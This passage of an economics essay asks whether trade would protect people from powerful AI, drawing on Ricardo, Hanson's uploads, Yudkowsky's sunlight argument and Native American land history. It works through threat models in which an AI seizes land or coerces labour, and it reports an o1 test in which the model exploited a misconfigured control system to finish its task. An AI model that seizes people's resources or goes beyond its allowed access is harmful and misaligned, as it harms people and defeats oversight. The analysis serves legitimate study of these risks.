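*You are not a horse* replies that horses had essentially one job, whereas demand for human work would reach zero only if none of the money anyone spent paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. That would be extreme, but wages can fall below subsistence long before demand reaches zero, as they did in the bottom row of the first table, where the cook still had as much work as before. Horses also had several jobs and moved between them quite successfully, from coaches to station carts, until a machine could do all of them. People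 are far more adaptable, but AGI can by definition do any job they switch to.

Ownership and votes are more robust differences, because they don't depend on being good at anything. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (excerpted in DeLong 2015, *Must-Read*), Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that people can own capital, which keeps them economically relevant even if nobody needs their labour, and that they can vote for policies to avoid the horse's fate. They add that ownership of capital has always been very unequal and has recently become more so. Someone with land or shares in AI companies can gain from the changes that ruin someone with neither, whose only protection is the vote.

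Another difference between horses and people favours people. The horse essay concedes that AI could lower the cost of many more goods than tractors did. Tractors made feed cheaper but did little to reduce the cost of stables, vets and the farmer's time. If AI builds houses and provides medical care at almost no cost, the wage a person needs to survive also falls, though not below the cost of the land and energy needed to produce their food.

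### Smith's exception for energy

Smith is optimistic about jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, but he makes an exception for energy. If making more compute took only energy, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to produce more AI. AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until most people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or food.

Higher energy prices raise both the most a cook can earn and the cook's cost of living. In the running example, an hour of machine time costs $1, including 20 cents for electricity and upkeep. If the 20 cents is all electricity and the price of electricity rises fivefold, an hour of machine time costs $1.80. The most the cook can earn then rises from 10 to 18 cents, because the competing machine is more expensive. But the cook's own electricity bill also rises fivefold, so the cook gains only if energy is a smaller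 share of the cost of living than of the cost of running the machine.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that AI's need for land, capital and electricity will keep compute scarce relative to human labour. It may well do so, and scarce compute does support wages. But a shortage of land or electricity, unlike the shortage of memory chips, also raises the cost of living.

Smith gives two examples of rich, distant buyers outbidding local people for essential resources. Farming businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. The Indian example suggests that ordinary trade can contribute to mass death when a government doesn't intervene.

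He nonetheless thinks most governments would intervene if AI threatened human lives, by limiting the resources it uses or taxing its owners. He also doubts that energy will be the main constraint, because energy prices haven't changed much while chip factories have become far more expensive, a trend known as Rock's Law.

By 2026 he had moved this exception to the front of the essay. In the preface to his repost, he writes that the real economic danger is AI using up the land and energy people need, more than AI taking all the jobs. He suggests reading the essay as an argument for limiting data centres. He does not go as far as the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates, but favours laws that keep AI from taking too much of the resources people live on.

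The form of the limit matters. Suppose the village can ban data centres, tax land rents, or reserve 3,500 of its 10,000 plots for food. If it reserves the plots, there is more farmland than the villagers need, so competition among landowners brings the price of a meal back to about 5 cents.

| Policy | What the village has left after feeding everyone | How the landless eat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban data centres | $650 a day | From their wages |
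| Reserve 3,500 plots for food | $6,825 a day | From their wages |
| No limit, with a 21% tax on land rents | $7,300 a day | From their wages and the tax |

The ban feeds everyone but gives up almost all the gains from trade. Reserving some of the land leaves the village with only about 7% less than the tax would, and lets the landless live on their wages without depending on continued transfers. Landowners lose about $3,325 a day in rent under the reserve compared with no limit, so they have a reason to lobby against it. They have less reason to oppose the tax, which costs them $1,980, but the landless would then depend on the tax staying in place for as long as AI wants the land.

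## AI that wants nothing for itself, and who gains from it

The data centres in the village earn money, but the machines keep none of it. In Ricardo's example, both sides want something and keep part of the gain, so the English end up with more wine and the Portuguese with more cloth. A machine can do a trader's work without having any use for wine or cloth, and then its share of the gains from trade goes to whoever controls it.

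Grace (2026), in *AI*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, separates two changes that people often conflate: a flood of cognitive labour, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains, and the arrival of "new guys", her name for agents that have goals of their own and act on them. The labour could arrive without the agents, since a tool can do useful thinking without having an agenda. But she expects companies to build agents too, because an AI that can act independently is worth more than a set of tools that a person has to operate. She thinks the flood of labour would be very good by itself, and that even a very unequal distribution of it wouldn't be fatal. She fears that most of it will end up under the control of new agents whose values nobody knows.

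Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, draws a similar distinction in economic terms. He treats both people and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain or multiply themselves and supply work in return, whereas textbooks treat people as agents who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects that people invest in. An entity doesn't need to be conscious to fit his description, and he gives computer viruses as an example. His framework allows an economy made up only of machines, so a trade may have no person on either side.

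### If AI is a tool, people trade with its owners

A thousand machines with one owner add only one customer for cloth, whereas a thousand Portuguese winemakers would add a thousand. The owner can spend the rest of what the machines earn on land, more machines or human services, but how much of it reaches people without AI depends on the tastes of a fairly small group of owners.

One reply is that most people will be owners too. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation will cause wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but argue that most people will still be vastly better off. (All three work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, and the essay ends with a job advertisement.) Their reason is that people also get income from investments, property and pensions, which will pay far more in a far richer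 economy.

To see how much ownership would be enough, take an invented economy of 1,000 people that produces $100 million a year. Everyone earns a wage of $60,000, and the other $40 million goes to the owners of capital. Full automation then makes output ten times as large and wages fall to nothing. Owners now get the whole $1 billion, 25 times as much as before. If everyone's slice of the capital stays the same, so does everyone's investment income:

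| Investment income before | Total income before | Total income after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $60,000 | Nothing |
| $500 | $60,500 | $12,500 |
| $2,500 | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| $40,000 (an equal share) | $100,000 | $1 million |

Anyone whose investments paid more than a twenty-fourth of their wage comes out ahead. The person who breaks even owns about a sixteenth of an equal share, which supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that even small amounts of capital will probably be enough for a comfortable retirement.

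But the table's figures are right only if a saver's fraction of the capital doesn't shrink as the economy grows. New machines belong to whoever pays for them. If the stock of capital grows tenfold and a saver spends all their investment income, their fraction shrinks to a tenth of what it was, and that income rises only 2.5-fold, from $2,500 to $6,250. To break even, someone who spends all their investment income would have needed to start with $40,000 a year from investments, which is a full equal share. The savings also have to be in assets that gain from AI. Shares in a company that AI puts out of business won't help, and a retirement income buys less food if demand for data centres raises the price of land, as it did in the village.

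### People with no share

The person in the top row has nothing to live on except transfers, which would be cheap. A 6% tax on the new economy's income would raise $60 million, enough to pay all 1,000 people their old wage. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US GDP grew tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Those payments would total about $40 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of the larger economy.

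They expect governments to do something like this because social spending in developed countries has risen over a century from less than 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%. They don't think the rich could stop it, arguing that if the rich had that much power, progressive income tax would have disappeared long ago.

They concede that people who own almost nothing before full automation may live dreary lives or even starve, but consider this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Most people are not citizens of such countries. A call-centre worker in a poor country who loses their job to a foreign data centre may own no part of it, and can't vote in the country that taxes its owners.

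Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to Qatar's citizens and AI to its migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but only citizens qualify for most government benefits, including a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and early retirement at 50. Qatar shows that a small group can live very well on work done by others. But its government decides who belongs to that group, and nothing in the comparison ensures that everyone now alive will be among the people who live on AI's work.

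Their other precedent is child labour, which declined as machines made families richer. Children could stop working because their parents earned enough to support them and, in most cases, loved them, whereas adults who stop working would rely on the state.

### Whether the state would still need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that states would remain so generous. Governments serve people partly because voters can remove them, and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI supplied the tax revenue and the police, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens, who could no longer strike or rebel effectively.

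On this view, redistribution has a drawback that is easy to miss. Citizens who live on payments from the state instead of paying taxes to it lose economic influence over the government, while the government gains influence over them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues similarly that labour-replacing AI would weaken society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power.

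Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or other outside income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Citizens of Qatar, a standard case, have little say in who governs them, which fits the argument, but they are very well looked after, which counts against any claim that a state neglects people as soon as it can do without their taxes. However, as Kulveit and colleagues note, rentier governments hand out money partly to keep the loyalty of elites and soldiers. A government with automated security forces would have less reason to pay for that loyalty.

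The century of rising social spending fits both views. Rich countries may spend more because they can afford to, or because they needed healthy, educated workers and feared organised labour. Pensioners and disabled people are a better test, since states support them without needing their work. But they live among working relatives, and in democracies they vote alongside them. No country has tried to support a population in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

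The two positions may also describe different stages. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could at first live well on dividends and state payments while losing influence over what the economy produces, which they call relative disempowerment. A more extreme outcome would be absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. High living standards in the first decades after full automation would therefore not settle which position is right.

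Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback in their account makes things worse, whereas societies usually notice what is happening to them and fight over it. This isn't quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that firms would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Still, Jedlička is probably right that there would be a fight. People would be in a much stronger position to win it while employers and armies still needed them.

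They would also need to think for themselves about what to demand. Grace observes that everyone is born with one brain's worth of cognitive labour and keeps some of it for their own use, including working out their political interests. Working out those interests becomes harder when opponents can buy enormous amounts of thinking.

People who own shares depend less on annual budgets, but their shares still depend on the state. As *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) puts it, a property right is often a row in a database, and it means something only if the state is able and willing to enforce it.

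### To hire a person or build a worker

An AI with goals of its own may want people only for the work they do, and it can build robots to do that work instead. Suppose it needs solar panels cleaned, and a person and a robot clean equally fast. The robot costs $14,600 to build and lasts 14,600 working hours, which comes to $1 an hour, plus 20 cents for electricity.

A person who relies on the AI for everything needs $16 a day to live, or $2 for each hour of an eight-hour day. Monitoring the person costs 50 cents an hour in computing. People also fall ill, argue and refuse, so one paid hour in six produces nothing. Each hour of finished work therefore costs $3.

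A second person has a house and a vegetable garden. They will clean panels for 10 cents an hour because an hour in the garden yields slightly less. The cost of monitoring and the lost hours are the same as for the first person.

| Who cleans the panels | Cost of an hour's finished work |
| --- | --- |
| Person who relies on the AI for food and shelter | $3.00 |
| New robot | $1.20 |
| Person with their own food and shelter | $0.72 |
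| Robot that is already built and has nothing else to do | $0.20 |

The gardener is the kind of trader Ricardo had in mind, someone who owns resources and can stay at home. The AI would hire the gardener rather than build a robot if the gardener accepts less than 50 cents an hour. But if it already has an idle robot, it wouldn't take the gardener even for free, because monitoring a person costs more than the robot's electricity.

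If all the robots are busy with other work worth $5 an hour, even the person who costs $3 an hour is worth hiring. But it is also worth building more robots, so the person's job lasts only until there are enough robots.

*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* points out that the work five-year-olds could do already isn't worth the cost of dealing with them. Nobody thinks their unemployment disproves Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage.

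If Restrepo's ceiling on wages falls below the cost of a person's food, no wage would be acceptable to both that person and an employer. The cook in the first example could bargain for part of the gain, but an AI that wants nothing for itself has no wage to negotiate. It needs only its running cost covered, and its builder keeps the rest.

### Could the AI trust what it builds?

All this assumes that an AI can build workers that want nothing for themselves, which people haven't yet learned to do reliably. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) argues that an AI might have the same trouble.

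Gans, an economist, starts from a model of a jungle with no property rights, where the strong take what they want from the weak. He adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were stronger than everyone else and could always use more material, it would take everything, but it starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, so in the model the paperclip AI can become powerful only by building an AI whose goal is power.

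The new AI would be stronger than the paperclip maker that built it and would want the same resources for a different purpose. It would take them, and there would be no paperclips. A paperclip maker clever enough to foresee this won't build the new AI. Gans concludes that such AIs would remain powerless and get their resources through voluntary trade, so they couldn't make people worse off.

Even if he is right, this would do little for human employment. In his model, the paperclip maker does build AIs to do research, because they don't accumulate power and it can withhold resources from them. By the same reasoning, it could safely build a robot that cleans solar panels. Distrust would help the person who costs $3 an hour only if it added more than $1.80 to the hourly cost of a new robot, which is over three times the cost of monitoring a person.

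Humans could more plausibly keep jobs that involve power, such as guarding the paperclip maker's stores. A human guard would be weaker than an AI guard, and so less likely to overpower the employer but also less useful against anyone else.

Voluntary trade also doesn't protect people as fully as Gans suggests. The village's landless families lost the ability to buy a day's food, even though nobody took anything from them.

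Gans acknowledges that his argument depends heavily on the assumption that an AI can't improve itself directly. If it can become more powerful without changing its goals, it has no reason not to, and he says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. He also considers whether the paperclip maker could build a power-seeking AI with the goal of handing over everything it gains. He doubts it, because the second AI could never be certain it had gained enough, and might keep using resources to accumulate power when its builder would rather turn them into paperclips.

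Building an exact copy of itself seems to be an easier way for the paperclip maker to avoid a control problem. Under Gans's definition, a control problem arises only when an AI and its builder have different interests. An exact copy would also want paperclips, so the original wouldn't mind if the copy took its wire. An AI that wanted wealth for itself would have more to fear from its copies, since each would want the wealth for itself. So whether an AI can trust a workforce of copies may depend on whether its goals are about the world or about its own share of it.

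### When the AI is the weaker party

Trade might also fail to protect AI workers. If an AI has interests of its own but people or other AIs control the hardware it runs on, the AI is the one that has to sell its labour, and its employer can copy it.

Hanson (1994) worked through this for uploads in *If Uploads Come First*. Uploads are computer models of particular human brains, and they think, behave and want things as the originals would. In his example, a contract lawyer considers letting someone pay to copy her. He argues that she would agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, even if it had to start out in debt for the hardware it ran on.

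Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy must pay $4,000 a year on its loan and $1,000 for electricity and repairs, and that the lawyer thinks its life would be worth living with another $1,000 to spend. Lawyers earn $100,000 a year, so lenders are keen to pay for copies. She keeps agreeing until there are so many that the wage has fallen to $6,000. Then a second lawyer becomes an upload, and would consider a copy's life worth living with only $100 to spend. The second lawyer's copies can work for $5,100, so the first lawyer's copies lose their jobs, along with every human lawyer who needs more than $5,100.

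The rest of the profession can't stop this by holding out for higher pay, because a few uploads who will accept very little can supply as many lawyers as the market will hire. Hanson expects lenders to speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they are the most likely to repay. Soon most uploads would be copies of the few who value life even when it is hard or short.

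At $5,100 a year, nearly four fifths of each copy's wage goes to the lender. Hanson writes that people who own shares in the lending companies could stop working and still get richer, as long as uploads repay their loans. He suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before the change, which would put them in the lower half of the earlier table. An Econlib post about a conversation with Hanson on intelligent machines in general describes the same division, in which humans consume well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep going.

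This is consistent with the theory of trade. Each copy gains by working, because without the job it couldn't pay for its hardware and would stop running. But that makes almost any wage an improvement. Many copies also compete for work, and the more crowded side of a market gains less from trade.

Hanson doesn't regard the copies' poverty as a harm. He compares an upload that chooses to have many poor copies to parents who choose to have children even though they would be richer without them. The comparison is less reassuring when lenders pick which upload gets to make that choice, because they have an incentive to pick one that will agree to almost anything.

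### Workers that don't ask for more

A developer building AI from scratch could train it to enjoy its work and want no pay, rather than having to search for a compliant lawyer. The lowest wage the AI would accept would then be zero, and the employer would get the entire gain from trade.

Wanting nothing for itself makes an AI a good tool if it has no interests, but raises ethical objections if the AI can be harmed or benefited. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that creating a class of AI systems with moral standing similar to a human's who devote themselves to human interests, even with the utmost pleasure, would be the ethical equivalent of creating a master race and a race of "self-abnegating slaves". Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI with moral status to serve people willingly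 would violate its autonomy.

Trade theory takes wants as given and counts a party as better off when it gets more of what it wants, so it can't be used to identify a wrong of this kind. By that standard, an AI that wants only to serve loses nothing by working for free. But if its welfare consists of something other than satisfying the wants its developer gave it, a voluntary trade can still be bad for it. A legal right to refuse work wouldn't help much, since the AI would never use it.

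Schwitzgebel thinks AI persons should generally have proper self-respect. He holds that a person with self-respect of this kind can't be relied on to put others' goals first, or to avoid harming others when its own interests warrant it. An employer would have to bargain with such AI persons, and people could become the weaker side as the AI grew more capable.

A more capable AI could also shape what people want. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* compares people dealing with such an AI to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change the child's mind, sometimes by manipulation but often just by pointing out consequences. If an AI can do the same to adults, it can persuade them to be content with worse terms instead of offering better ones, and their trades with it will still be voluntary.

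## When taking pays more than trading

Persuasion still leaves people free to refuse an offer and keep what they have. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that freedom, so it does not compare trading with taking.

A self-interested party that is strong enough to take will do so if

value of the other side's resources in its own use − cost of seizing them > its gain from trade

Taking pays more than trading when what is seized is worth more than the cost of seizing it plus the gain from trade that is lost. The cost of seizing includes any fighting, the damage it does and the expense of holding on afterwards. Taking usually ends the trade because, for example, someone who has lost the land that feeds them won't be around to work.

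### One garden, two answers

The gardener who cleaned solar panels cost the AI 72 cents for each hour of finished work, compared with $1.20 for a new robot. An eight-hour day produced 6 hours and 40 minutes of finished work, so hiring the gardener saved the AI $3.20 a day. Suppose the garden grows the gardener's three meals a day, and the AI could put machines on the same land. At the village's land prices, the land would be worth $2.85 a day to the AI.

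| | New robot costs $1.20 an hour | New robot costs 80 cents an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's daily gain from hiring the gardener | $3.20 | $0.53 |
| Daily value of the garden to the AI | $2.85 | $2.85 |
| Taking pays if seizure costs less than | Never pays, even if seizure is free | $2.32 a day |

In the first case, the AI leaves the garden alone only out of self-interest. In the second, the only difference is that robots are cheaper. The gardener works as well as before for the same pay, so the AI still gains from the trade, but it now gains more by taking the land unless seizure is expensive.

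Seizure is mostly a one-off expense, while the land stays useful. At an interest rate of 5%, $2.32 a day forever is worth about $17,000 now, so the AI would gain from evicting one gardener if doing so cost less than that.

The AI could also offer to buy the garden. The land is worth the same to the AI whether bought or seized, so the choice depends only on which takes fewer resources.

### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

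Yudkowsky applies this kind of comparison to the Sun in reply to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson shell) would have to give up that fraction of its energy to let sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he wouldn't necessarily hand it over.

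People might hope to trade for the light. Yudkowsky likens this to raising the $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts that two countries can both gain from trade in the way Ricardo described. But for trade to protect Earth's sunlight, people would have to use that sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

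Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 22 megawatts for each of 8 billion people. If an AI turned only a fifth of that light into electricity, and each of its robots used about 100 watts, as a human body does, it could run more than 40,000 robots for every person alive. By this rough calculation, which leaves aside the cost of the robots and collectors, each person would have to be worth more to the AI than those 40,000 robots for trading to pay more than taking.

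The AI could take the light without invading Earth. If it were building the shell anyway, it would only have to fill in the gap it would otherwise have left, and this might take almost no extra effort.

But people don't need all that light to survive. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of what Earth receives, would power every human body. Growing food would take more, because plants waste most of their light. He uses the figure to show that an AI that cared about people would give up very little by keeping them alive. The figure also suggests a middle outcome, in which an AI with some use for human work takes the sunlight and keeps people alive on a small ration. People would be trading with the AI again, but they could no longer refuse to trade.

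The sunlight argument also applies only to an AI that can build on that scale. An AI confined to Earth's surface would compete with people for particular sites, as in the village, and might find most of them not worth seizing. The same AI could have good reason to trade for years and then to stop once it can build on that larger scale.

### What the AI would have to want

Yudkowsky also assumes that the AI is indifferent to people and that it wants more resources however many it has. He relies on these premises to argue that an AI would want Earth's sunlight, which the arithmetic doesn't show.

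Yudkowsky openly acknowledges how much his argument depends on the AI not caring about people. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, he writes, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to, and very little on the size of his fortune. If an AI cared about people even slightly, we would have good reason to expect it to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, because it would give up so little by doing so. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care in this way, but he doesn't argue for that here.

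On the second premise, he points to what companies will pay for. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would continue. This is a strong reason to expect some AI systems to be ambitious in their work, but a weaker reason to expect them to want resources for their own purposes, since a company can't sell the services of an AI that takes the company's property.

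Yudkowsky also describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the answer. He argues that training an AI on hard problems makes it this tenacious by default. The test is good evidence that the model persists at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that the model would have kept gathering computers once it had the answer.

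His more technical argument is that training is likely to leave an AI with a jumble of goals, at least one of which it could always advance a little further with more energy. One such goal is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's energy, so the argument is hard to dismiss. Even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, if that took the least effort. But the argument depends on how training shapes goals, and someone can reject it while agreeing that human labour couldn't pay for Earth's sunlight.

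### What ants could do for people

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do useful work for people. She is answering the common objection that AI won't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. Ants could clean inside pipes, deliver glue to cracks, or look for smoke inside walls, and farmers have used them against pests since about the year 400. People can get almost none of this work by force, since killing the ants would get them only dirt and a few crumbs.

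Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accept sugar, and she allows $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, about the weight of a bread roll, so one colony could keep the floor clean. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

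At those prices, the ants are worth hiring if they save about nine minutes of a cleaner's time each day. That seems achievable, though scattered crumbs are harder to collect than meat from a single carcass. The saving would disappear if someone had to spend nine minutes a day instructing the ants and checking their work. The case for hiring ants is stronger for pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, which are much harder for people to clean but probably not for ants.

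Grace concludes that the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it, and an ant may not remember a deal five minutes later. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to trade between them. Grace points out that even simple deals with ants would benefit people, such as promising the ants a plate of honey in the garden, or promising not to kill them, if they leave the house.

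Getting honey leaves the ants better off than if people had ignored them, whereas being spared only leaves them better off than if people had poisoned them. A bargain in which people promise only to spare the ants can therefore benefit both sides and still be a threat.

Ants also occupy land, which people can take. A builder has little reason to bargain with an ant nest on the site, because digging the foundations will destroy it with no extra effort. If the builder could warn the ants, they might at least move to nearby land. A warning would help people much less if the AI wanted the nearby land too.

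Grace concedes the most serious limit on the comparison. People can't make a machine that does everything an ant does, but she accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, and she wonders whether AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with people. She doesn't assume this will happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful for a range of niche tasks for a while. Her argument shows that there can be gains from trade despite an enormous gap in power, but it doesn't show that the gardener would gain more from trade than the garden is worth.

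### Buying and seizing land in North America

European settlers arrived in North America with royal charters for land that Native nations already controlled. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why the two sides sometimes negotiated over the land and sometimes fought. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they concluded that it depended on how much each side stood to lose by fighting compared with negotiating. If one side stands to lose less by fighting, perhaps because it gets better weapons, more disputes end in violence.

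Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of their findings. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and after the army expanded in the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaty-making stopped. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics dates the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, to about 1830.

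At first, seizing Native land was expensive. Carlos, Feir and Redish explain in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) that the new republic had little money and no standing army, and feared that Native nations would side with European powers. Native fighters also arguably had better weapons, since bows were more accurate than the guns of the time and quicker to reload. By 1790 the government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war started by a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He preferred to send troops against the intruders.

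Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the later change to the standing army. Before that, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Once the country had a professional army, taxpayers nationwide paid for the fighting, and soldiers had careers that benefited from it. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a strongly anti-government essay that draws on their article, adds that railway companies shifted their costs to the public in the same way. This mattered even if war became no cheaper overall, because it became cheaper for the people who wanted the land.

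But at the same time, the settler population rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, railways crossed the plains, and the Supreme Court weakened Native nations' legal claim to their land. We can't separate the army's effect from the effects of these other changes by counting treaties and battles.

The value of the land mattered too. Georgia wanted the Cherokee nation's productive farms, and a gold discovery in the early 1830s made its territory more valuable. The army later marched the remaining Cherokee to Oklahoma. In Michigan, where officials also pressed Native communities to go west, only 651 of about 8,000 people left. Carlos and colleagues think this was probably because fewer settlers wanted the land.

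Treaties ranged from free exchange to outright theft, all under the threat of war, according to Carlos and colleagues. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, and the government then reneged on the payment, according to the Independent Institute. The government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. The number of treaties therefore overstates how much of the early period was voluntary trade.

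Only the government could legally buy Native nations' land, so settlers could not legally bid against each other for it. The terms seem to have got worse as more settlers wanted the land. Carlos and colleagues find that even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a nation more likely to cede its land within the decade. They also cite Spirling's study of 595 agreements and laws, whose language became harsher over the century.

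Signing a treaty did not guarantee that a Native nation would keep its land. In 1851 and 1852, more than 100 nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole US Army couldn't have kept miners out once digging there became profitable. In 1871, Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations.

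AI could follow the same sequence, buying land while it is hard to seize and breaking the agreements once seizure is easy. It could also move much faster, because a population of AI workers can grow far more quickly than a population of settlers. An AI acting on its own would have more reason to avoid wasteful wars, because it would pay for them itself, whereas the settlers who gained most from war paid for little of it. But Native nations began with a military advantage that people might never have over a superintelligence.

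### Gains from the fur trade

Further north, Europeans wanted beaver pelts, which were harder to seize. Beaver hats came into fashion in the late sixteenth century, and the best pelts came from places with severe winters, mostly in what is now Canada. Native hunters traded them for iron tools, firearms, kettles, blankets and cloth.

Carlos and Lewis, in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, describe these hunters as effective bargainers who had a higher standard of living in the eighteenth century than most European workers. Their earlier article, *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy* (2001), examines purchases at York Factory, a trading post on Hudson Bay. As fur prices rose between 1716 and 1770, Native traders spent more of their income on tobacco, alcohol and other luxuries and less on tools and household goods, as one would expect of people who had become richer.

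The hunters could have done better still with more buyers. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* explains that the Hudson's Bay Company was the only buyer of furs and the only seller of European goods in the areas it controlled. It paid in credit, so hunters had to spend their earnings at the post where they sold their furs. The company didn't pay them in cash until the late nineteenth century, when railways were bringing rival traders closer.

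The condition for taking helps explain why trade lasted around Hudson Bay. Few Europeans wanted to farm its shores, so the land was worth little to them without the people who lived there. Those people knew how to find beaver and survive the winter, and an army couldn't seize that knowledge. The Europeans were stronger, but they had little to gain and much to lose by driving them out.

A large difference in wealth and technology doesn't always lead to dispossession, and the weaker side can prosper for generations. People might be in the hunters' position for as long as AI needs skills it can't cheaply reproduce and has better places to put its machines than where people live, but neither condition has to last. An AI that learned to reproduce those skills cheaply would lose its reason to trade, and cold, empty land might suit machines better than it suited farmers. Native Americans later fell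 behind, as Carlos and Lewis note, so even a long run of gains from trade gave them no lasting security.

### Taking labour instead of land

A stronger party can also take labour by threatening people. The ability to communicate, which makes trade possible in Grace's account, also makes this coercion possible, because a threat works only if its target understands it. Nobody could frighten an ant into cleaning a pipe, for example.

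*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) says that for much of history, most workers took jobs, or accepted their terms, under force or the threat of it. In the paper's model, an employer can spend money on "guns", which make refusing a job worse and so reduce what a worker will accept. Coerced workers put in more effort, but coercion always lowers total welfare, because the workers lose more than the employer gains.

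An employer has more to gain from coercing people who would otherwise earn a high wage. The gardener cleans panels for 10 cents an hour, eight hours a day, but may work for nothing if the AI threatens to destroy the garden. That would save the AI 80 cents a day, so the threat is worthwhile only if it costs less than that to make and carry out. Now suppose robots cost $1.20 an hour and the gardener has bargained for 50 cents, the most the AI would pay. The threat would then save the AI $4 a day.

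In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar used similar reasoning to explain slavery and serfdom. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, landowners would have to pay free workers high wages, so they have a strong incentive to deny workers their freedom. But historians have also used scarce labour to explain the decline of feudalism, because scarce workers can find better terms elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two opposing effects of a worker shortage on coercion. A shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes each coerced worker more valuable, but it also improves workers' alternatives, which makes them harder to coerce. They show that a shortage increases coercion only if it raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of those alternatives. If employers have to buy their guns before they know whether they will find any workers, a shortage also discourages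 coercion by making that purchase riskier.

AI that can copy its workers would remove Domar's motive for forced labour, because forcing a person to work saves almost nothing when labour is abundant. But an AI with no use for human labour would also lack a slaveholder's reason to keep workers alive. The risk of forced labour is greater earlier on, if an AI can already threaten people but still needs them to build its chip factories and power plants. Human workers would then be scarce and valuable, and how easily the AI could coerce them would depend largely on their alternatives. Someone who can grow their own food, or work for an employer the AI doesn't control, is harder to coerce than someone who relies on the AI for food.

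Acemoglu and Wolitzky find coercion less viable in industries where workers have to invest in their relationship with a particular employer, for example by learning skills that are useful only there. This gives some protection to an engineer who must spend years getting to know one factory, but very little to someone who wipes solar panels.

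## Why a stronger party might still choose to trade

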